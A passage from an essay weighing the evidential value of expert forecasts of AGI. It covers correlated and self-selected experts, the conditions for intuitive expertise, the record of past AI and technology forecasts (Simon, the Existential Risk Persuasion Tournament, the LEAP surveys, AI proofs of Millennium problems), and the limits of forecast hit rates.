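*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) introduced the idea of converting correlated experts into a smaller number of independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would be equivalent to 2,778 ÷ (1 + 2,777 × 0.1), or about 10, independent experts. As the number of respondents grows, the equivalent number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at this correlation no survey could be worth more than ten independent experts.

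| Average correlation (r) | 100 judges are worth | 2,778 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Correlation here means correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the dates of eclipses because they are right, but their small remaining errors may still be independent.

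Nobody can calculate r for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives and the errors are known, but economists' forecasts offer a comparison. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of American professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They repeatedly drew random groups of different sizes, averaged each group's forecasts and measured the squared error. Averaging 20 forecasters reduced the squared error to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, and nearly all of the gain came from the first five people. Under the formula, this implies correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, so a whole panel of economists is worth fewer than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, likewise say that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information.

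AI researchers' forecasts of dates may be less correlated than economists' forecasts. They are spread over many decades, which means that much of each researcher's error is individual and will average out. But the error they share could also be decades long, and averaging does not remove it. Researchers nearly all agree that AGI is possible. If they are wrong about that, they share the error, most likely because of an obstacle that none of them has noticed.

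Suppose that one researcher's belief in AGI has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 2,778 researchers all agreed and were fully independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5 to the power of 2,778, which has 490 digits. No poll can justify that much confidence. Ten independent believers would give a ratio of about 58, and the equivalent of 1.7 would give about 2. The formula is only a rough guide here because it applies to averages of numerical estimates, not yes-or-no beliefs. Expert agreement could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured, and surveying more than a hundred people adds little.

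### Who enters the field

Even experts who think independently may not be a fair sample of informed opinion, because people who consider a goal hopeless rarely spend their careers on it. Suppose half of 1,000 students think AGI is possible, and 10% of these believers and 1% of the doubters go into AGI research. The field will have 50 believers and 5 doubters, so about 91% of its specialists will think AGI is possible. That figure would be the same if AGI were impossible, because the students chose their field before doing any research.

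Nearly all theologians of a given religion believe in its God, but most of them already did when they began, and their training doesn't include an experiment that might change their minds. So their agreement is weak evidence that God exists, though they are the right people to ask what a medieval text means. Parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar claims, do run experiments. But one who finds nothing year after year has good reason to leave, so those who remain are disproportionately people who believe they have found something. Most psychologists and physicists, who have relevant knowledge but no career in parapsychology, are unconvinced.

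Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human emissions are warming the planet. A student can start studying oceans or ice without any view on what is warming the planet, and a climate scientist who doubted the consensus could still have a career in the field. Physicists and geologists reach the same conclusion from their own evidence. Oil companies had the money and the motive to find a serious flaw in it. The warming that scientists predicted has also happened.

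So the important questions are whether people held the belief before they joined, whether their work could have changed it, and whether informed outsiders share it. The answer to the first question varies among AI researchers. Most authors at AI conferences work on narrower problems and don't need to believe in AGI, so in this respect they are more like climate scientists, while people who join a company founded to build AGI are more like theologians. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of forecasts, makes a similar distinction. It calls the leaders of AI companies "obviously selected to be bullish" and treats surveys of the wider field as a way to reduce this selection bias.

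It is less clear whether the work could change a researcher's mind. A failed experiment can discredit a method, but no experiment can show that every method tried before 2100 will fail, so a believer can always hope the next idea will work. Parapsychologists can do the same, but AI researchers also produce successes that outsiders can check. Anyone can give a chatbot a legal question or a piece of code and look at the answer.

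Informed outsiders seem to share the belief. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median superforecaster was as confident of AGI this century as the median expert. Superforecasters did not choose careers in AI, so selection into the field cannot explain their answer. Some may have adopted the experts' view, though, and their answers would then only repeat it. Selection probably explains a good part of the confidence inside AGI companies and much less of it elsewhere.

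### Jobs, funding and prestige

After people join a field, their employers and funders can still affect what they say. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion from a company's study is therefore weak evidence, because companies' studies nearly always reach one, while an unfavourable conclusion is surprising and deserves attention.

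The same reasoning applies to AI. An executive raising money for AGI would predict its arrival under almost any circumstances, whereas an employee who doubts the company's main method may be speaking against her own interests. But drug companies may choose to test drugs that already look promising, so their favourable results may be partly deserved. AI companies and their staff may likewise have chosen their work because it looked promising.

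A bias can also affect a whole discipline. Goldman notes that researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings, especially to outsiders. Consulting more members of such a field would not correct the bias. AI researchers, even those who have never worked on AGI, benefit when governments and investors think AI is about to transform the world.

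Other pressures lead some experts to doubt or play down the prospect of advanced AI. A scientist's reputation can suffer more from a bold prediction that fails than from excessive caution, so an academic who privately expects AGI soon may prefer to say "not in my lifetime". University researchers who cannot afford to train the largest models have an incentive to believe that scale is not enough and that the field needs the kind of ideas they can supply. A company that fears regulation may play down what its systems could become.

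Removing the effects of self-interest would probably make company leaders more sceptical, but not necessarily academics. The pressures on academics are more evenly balanced, and most of them concern dates and methods. A professor gains little from saying that machines will, or will not, match people at some time in the next 75 years.

### Can anyone be skilled at forecasting AI?

An honest and independent expert may still have no skill at the task. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. By contrast, the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agree that an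 expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert has had long practice at reading those signs, with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

Test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges do well by this standard, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal for professionals. They doubt that anyone can be skilled at long-range political forecasting, because history depends on too many accidents.

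Building AI systems meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher who changes how a model learns can often see within days whether it has improved, and she may do this hundreds of times in a career. Forecasting the year AGI will arrive meets neither condition, because no one has seen an AGI arrive and so no one has learned the signs that come before it. A researcher who predicts 2060 may also have retired or died before anyone knows whether she was right. The date also depends on wars, laws and investment, so predicting it is partly political forecasting.

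Skill at building AI is therefore poor evidence of skill at predicting it, and may even make predictions worse. Kahneman suspects that professionals become overconfident when they get good feedback on short-term tasks and then apply the same knowledge to long-term questions, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An AI researcher who is usually right about which experiments will work could easily feel just as sure about predictions for 2040. 80,000 Hours adds that a person can publish papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Superforecasters have proved their skill at predicting political and economic events in the near future, but they know less about AI, and their skill may not extend to something without precedent.

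Judging whether AGI is possible falls somewhere between building and forecasting. It does not require predicting elections or budgets, except in so far as these could delay AGI beyond 2100. AI researchers have also had repeated practice judging whether a difficulty was a real barrier or only a lack of data, computing power or ideas, and have then found out whether they were right. But each of those judgements was about a particular task, and no researcher has had a chance to practise judging whether AI could do nearly all intellectual work.

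Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also use explicit calculation to predict things they have never seen. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2130 because the theory of planetary motion has passed thousands of tests. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how much computing power or data human-level intelligence requires. They can extrapolate measured trends, which is better than intuition alone, but most survey respondents had probably not done so before answering.

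### What experts know that outsiders do not

These are reasons to discount expert opinion, but experts also know things that never appear in their published arguments. The leaders and staff of AI companies see systems months before anyone else, so 80,000 Hours gives some weight to company leaders' forecasts despite their obvious interest in sounding optimistic. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and companies usually announce breakthroughs sooner than disappointments. Still, several rival companies have each seen their own unreleased systems, so their confidence does not all come from one source.

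Experts may also know things that they cannot put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a ward for newborn babies who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, it emerged that they were using signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A researcher's feeling that a problem "looks solvable" may be knowledge of this kind, and a layperson who accepts only explicit arguments would dismiss it. But the nurses had seen many cases and soon found out which babies were ill, so their example supports an AI researcher's feel for the next experiment more than a feeling about AGI.

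Even when expert opinion deserves to be discounted, the alternative is usually to trust one's own judgment, which is worse. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that laypeople can reliably settle disputes between experts by using Goldman's method to judge the experts' reliability, but it accepts that trying to settle the technical question directly is extremely unpromising for a layperson. In forecasting AI, a layperson has all the experts' weaknesses, including the lack of feedback, without their knowledge of how the systems work.

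If the agreement of AI researchers turned out to be worthless as evidence, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and it would leave the odds that people can build AGI this century unchanged. The agreement would count against AGI only if experts were more likely to believe in AGI when it is impossible than when it is possible, and none of the biases described here has that effect. As Miller stresses, a consensus that fails his conditions may still be true, and the experts may still have good reasons for it.

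## How well have experts predicted AI?

Experts have made large mistakes about AI in both directions. The best-known forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s predicted advances decades too early. Most of the forecasts that people have been able to check since 2021 predicted advances too late.

### Early forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. His 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

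By 1985 machines could do very little of the work Simon had in mind. His chess forecast in effect came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. His theorem forecast arguably came true in 1996, when a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra.

Simon's forecasts became famous partly because they were bold, and many of his colleagues were more cautious. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach human-level intelligence. Most chose twenty years, fifty years or longer. Those who said fifty were much closer than Simon, whether or not today's systems count as human-level.

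### Always twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known study of past predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012, and found that more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. A date that far off is convenient for a forecaster, because it is soon enough to interest the public but few people will remember to check it.

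Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In AI Impacts' own analysis, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

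The clustering seems to have persisted. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years away, although the six made before 1980 were probably more optimistic than the rest. If people predict it in "about twenty years" in both 1975 and 2005, their predictions are little evidence of when it will arrive.

These were public statements, though, and people with an exciting date in mind are more likely to publish one. AI Impacts asks everyone it surveys the same question, and in its first survey the average wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years rather than twenty. The latest figure, 18 years, is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But if researchers always said "twenty years", the predicted date would get later with every survey. It has moved earlier, most sharply after ChatGPT appeared, so researchers were responding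 to something, even if late.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Most early predictions were too vague to score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began collecting forecasts of how AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Anyone could check these forecasts within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and that some results were far above what they had thought likely. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

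A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks. One was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI system did this in July 2025. The other three were about MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

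| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, giving each outcome between two and four times the probability. The questions are closely related, because a language model that reads and reasons better will improve on all of them, so the experts' true advantage is probably nearer to a single likelihood ratio of three or four. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, but this would be valid only if the questions were independent. Because the questions are related, the four underestimates are also closer to one mistake about the pace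 of progress than to four separate mistakes.

Across all 38 questions, including those about energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

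Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend, probably in part because forecasters shared much of their error on AI.

This result weakens the case for relying on experts for dates, since extending the trend line on a graph would have worked as well. Extending trends is of limited help with AGI, however. A trend line can show when a score will reach 90%, but someone still has to judge what score on what test would amount to doing nearly all intellectual work, and there is no past trend to extend for that judgment.

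### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year the LEAP survey asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

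OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. So AI did twice in fifteen months what the median expert had thought would probably take until the later 2030s.

The 60% forecast in the summary of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* makes the experts look better than they were, because it covers fifteen years. The 10% forecast for 2027 is a harder test, though one surprise does not refute it, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

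The doubters' written reasons show where they went wrong. Many argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem needs new concepts, which language models could not produce. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new design first. Others pointed to the institute's rules, which require at least two years between publication and a prize, and some concluded that 2027 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. They seem to have been forecasting the award instead of the solution, and they may still be right about the award. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the institute has made no award for either result, and that OpenAI does not intend to seek one.

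Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year to a year and a half. Doubters tended to dismiss this as corporate talk. A different company produced the solution twenty months after his statement.

AI Impacts had asked researchers about a similar milestone with a stricter condition. An AI system would receive a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, and would have to "solve one without more input from humans", as Grace and colleagues worded it. The question was when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years, in about 2050.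 This was the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks, ten years longer than for a robot that could wire a new house.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet that condition. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and proposed the initial strategy. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result comes much closer. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and Daily Baltic reports that the several mathematicians who coordinated them contributed no subject expertise. Coordination is still a kind of input, though, and the source of the ideas is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem for about a year, and Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports their allegation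 that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to publish first. OpenAI denies having seen it.

Even if neither result strictly qualifies, 2050 now looks far too late. The researchers also got the order wrong, which is in some ways more revealing than their error about the date. They expected this task to be the last of the 39 that AI would master, but AI had done most or all of it within three years.

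Forecasts in the next survey, in December 2024, were no better. The median date for the same milestone was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The average forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, was 2042, so the researchers in effect expected machines to surpass people at everything twelve years before a machine could solve a famous problem in mathematics. Some may have left such problems out of "every task" because human workers almost never solve them either, but it is more likely that respondents answered each question separately and never compared the two.

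Mathematicians also expected slower progress. In October 2026, Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050 (Hindustan Times, *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). The proof came about a month later. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to live to see even that proved (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*). On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was that an AI system would independently solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal by December 2035.

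### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One group did much better with short-range forecasts. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
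|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

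The aggregate forecast was about right on the benchmarks overall. It was nearly exact on two of them, too high on software repairs and too low on the other two. It was about half the true figure for revenue and more than three times the true figure for public concern. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

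Most of these forecasters were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them predicted HLMI by 2030. People who always expect fast progress will look skilful in a year of fast progress. They also forecast only one year ahead. Still, the results for Cybench and revenue show that they did not simply guess high.

LEAP's experts, by contrast, mostly guessed too low. In the white paper, the median expert forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI systems reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who sat on the panel. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after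 the survey closed, about five years early.

That last result is less dramatic than it sounds, because on a small test a moderate improvement can raise the score a lot. A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts were still much too low.

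LEAP's forecast of time horizons went out of date even faster. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

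Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he was also too cautious about mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. A low score tends to grow by multiplying, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He found that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

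Of the groups Todd compares, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by his account only slightly, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had graded five prominent forecasts and found that four had failed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The two assessments differ partly because the ledger does not count a forecast as correct if it comes true a year late, and because it selects the most attention-grabbing predictions. Five cases are also too few to support a success rate. But Hinton's forecast is a useful warning because it was about a whole job, and a machine that does well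 on a test of reading scans can't necessarily do the rest of a radiologist's work.

Forecasters most underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and in mathematics, and its revenue, but they were generally right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### What errors in both directions imply

Simon's failed prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 1985 is often given as a reason to doubt that it is possible. The more firmly someone believed his timetable, the more its failure should increase their doubt. Suppose that in 1965 someone saw an 80% chance that people would build human-level AI before 2100, including a 40% chance that they would do so by 1985. When 1985 passes without it, the remaining possibilities are that it arrives later but before 2100, which had a 40% chance, and that it doesn't arrive before 2100, which had a 20% chance. The probability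 that it arrives before 2100 therefore falls from 80% to 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%.

Now suppose instead that the person had been 95% sure that the machines would arrive by 1985 if they were possible at all. That leaves only 4% for a later arrival, against the same 20% for the machines being impossible, so once 1985 passes without them, the chance that they are possible falls to about 17%. Hardly anyone should have drawn that conclusion in 1985, because the timetable had more likely been worthless from the start. The chess forecast, for example, had failed by 1967, yet a computer beat the world champion only thirty years later.

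This defence has a weakness, however, because delay can never refute a claim that something is possible, while a claim that it is impossible is refuted as soon as someone does it. A list of past judgments about what AI could do will therefore contain many refuted sceptics and hardly any refuted optimists, even if the optimists had no special insight. The sceptics' errors show that particular supposed barriers were not real, but they do not give the optimists a track record on the general claim that advanced AI is achievable.

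Experts have underestimated AI progress for five years, which is some evidence, though not strong, that their median date for AGI, around the middle of the century, is also too late. The mistake has recurred in several groups, and LEAP's experts were still making it in the spring of 2026, after plenty of warning. But forecasters can learn, as Steinhardt's researchers did in their second year, and anyone who adjusts for a bias that forecasters have already corrected will overshoot. The underestimates also come mostly from one period and share one cause, an acceleration that few people expected to last. If it stops, forecasts that assume it continues will be too early.

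Predicting benchmark scores is also different from predicting when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is little reason to favor that date, because respondents in the same survey who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. The likelihood ratio between the two groups' views of HLMI is therefore close to 1. As Epoch AI explains, a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for HLMI because she thinks benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work.

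In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was similarly thought to require general intelligence, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove it doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The comparison with chess is limited, since Claude also writes software and answers legal questions, which no chess computer could do. But experts who misjudged how hard the Millennium problems were for AI may also misjudge, in either direction, how hard the remaining parts of ordinary intellectual work will be.

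The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range views to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophic risks this century have all been close to zero. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

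## How often do technology forecasts come true?

Few long-range forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, so people often look to other technologies for a longer track record. Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts and found that about a third to three-quarters came true, depending on the collection and what counted as success. These figures are hard to apply to AGI, partly because a forecast can fail even if the technology is possible.

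### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight technologists and futurists to grade the forecasts independently, and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The judges used a five-point scale whose top two grades were "Bingo" and "Okay", and a forecast counted as correct if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45% were correct by this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

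In computing and communication, however, about 80% of the forecasts were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave some of their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising.

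Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. This is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than an 83% chance, and so were hugely overconfident. This is some reason to be wary of the LEAP survey's median expert forecast of an 80% chance of AGI this century, although those experts were judging one technology with a much later deadline.

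### Later studies

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, then examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including many about population and the economy, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

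| Study | Forecasts checked | Years ahead | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 20 | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |

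"Close" here means that the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was close if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

Kott and Perconti used a more lenient test. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, and full marks required only that a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use, in any country. Some forecasts were also easy, such as predicting that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. But the test is the closest of the four to the question about AGI, because it does not require wide adoption.

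They also found that forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things. Technologies for sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. AGI would be an information technology, but that may not make it a safer forecast, since Herbert Simon's failed forecasts were about computers too. Unlike human-level intelligence, cheap communication and business computing were continuations of what computers already did in 1967.

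The studies disagree about how much experts contribute. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, while those that came from asking experts succeeded only 16% of the time. A random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test found only no evidence that the experts did worse than chance, which does not show that they did better. Nearly all these expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND document, so their low success rate may reflect the questions RAND asked more than the value of expert opinion.

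Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If that is right, experts could be trustworthy about whether AGI is possible but poor judges of when it will arrive. But Mullins's figures suggest otherwise. Excluding a few extreme cases, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from measured trends. The comparison is not quite fair, since a growing population will usually reach a predicted size eventually, while a predicted invention may never appear.

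### Why a hit rate means little by itself

You can't judge a forecaster's skill from a hit rate without knowing how hard the predictions were. Suppose two forecasters each make 100 predictions, and 40 of each come true. The cautious one predicted developments that most informed people already expected, and someone who simply assumed every trend would continue would have got 80 of them right. The bold one predicted surprising inventions, each of which informed people gave a 5% chance. Only the bold forecaster's next list would be worth reading, because that forecaster did eight times as well as informed people expected, while the cautious one did half as well as a simple rule.

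Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was, so we cannot tell which of these two forecasters Kahn and Wiener resembled. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, which funds research and charities, Muehlhauser found this problem in nearly every study of long-range forecasting he examined. He advised against drawing major conclusions even from Mullins's work, although Open Philanthropy had commissioned it.

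He gives several other reasons for caution. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, the RAND experts predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their record hard to judge. Being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

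Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. Mullins judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152 succeeded. The true hit rate would be 20% if all the unverified forecasts had failed and 63% if they had all succeeded, though both extremes are unlikely.

A forecaster's accuracy score can depend more on the scoring rules than on the forecasts. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy. When Dan Luu, who writes about technology, checked the list of predictions cited for that figure, he got 7%.

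A scoring rule can also hide the effect of how far ahead a forecast is made, if it permits more error in longer forecasts. Mullins allowed a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 19, so a guess about thirty years ahead was nearly three times as likely to succeed. The similar hit rates for forecasts made ten years ahead (34%) and more than twenty years ahead (36%) therefore don't show that people can predict the distant future as well as the near future.

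The forecasts that survive to be checked may also be unrepresentative, because people reprint predictions that turn out to be remarkably good or bad and forget the dull ones. Studies that start from a complete list, as Albright's did, avoid picking individual hits and misses, but the lists researchers can find still tend to come from famous authors and large institutions. Kott and Perconti also point out that checking past forecasts doesn't measure how often forecasters failed to predict a technology that did arrive.

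### Late, unwanted or impossible

A technology that arrives ten years after its predicted date was still possible, even though the forecaster got the date wrong. Only predictions that never come true could count against feasibility, so it matters how many of the failed predictions were just late.

None of the four studies gives this as a main result. Albright's scale separated "Not Yet" from "Oops", but averaging the grades blurs the difference. If half the judges said "Okay" and half said "Oops", the average would be "Not Yet", though no judge chose it.

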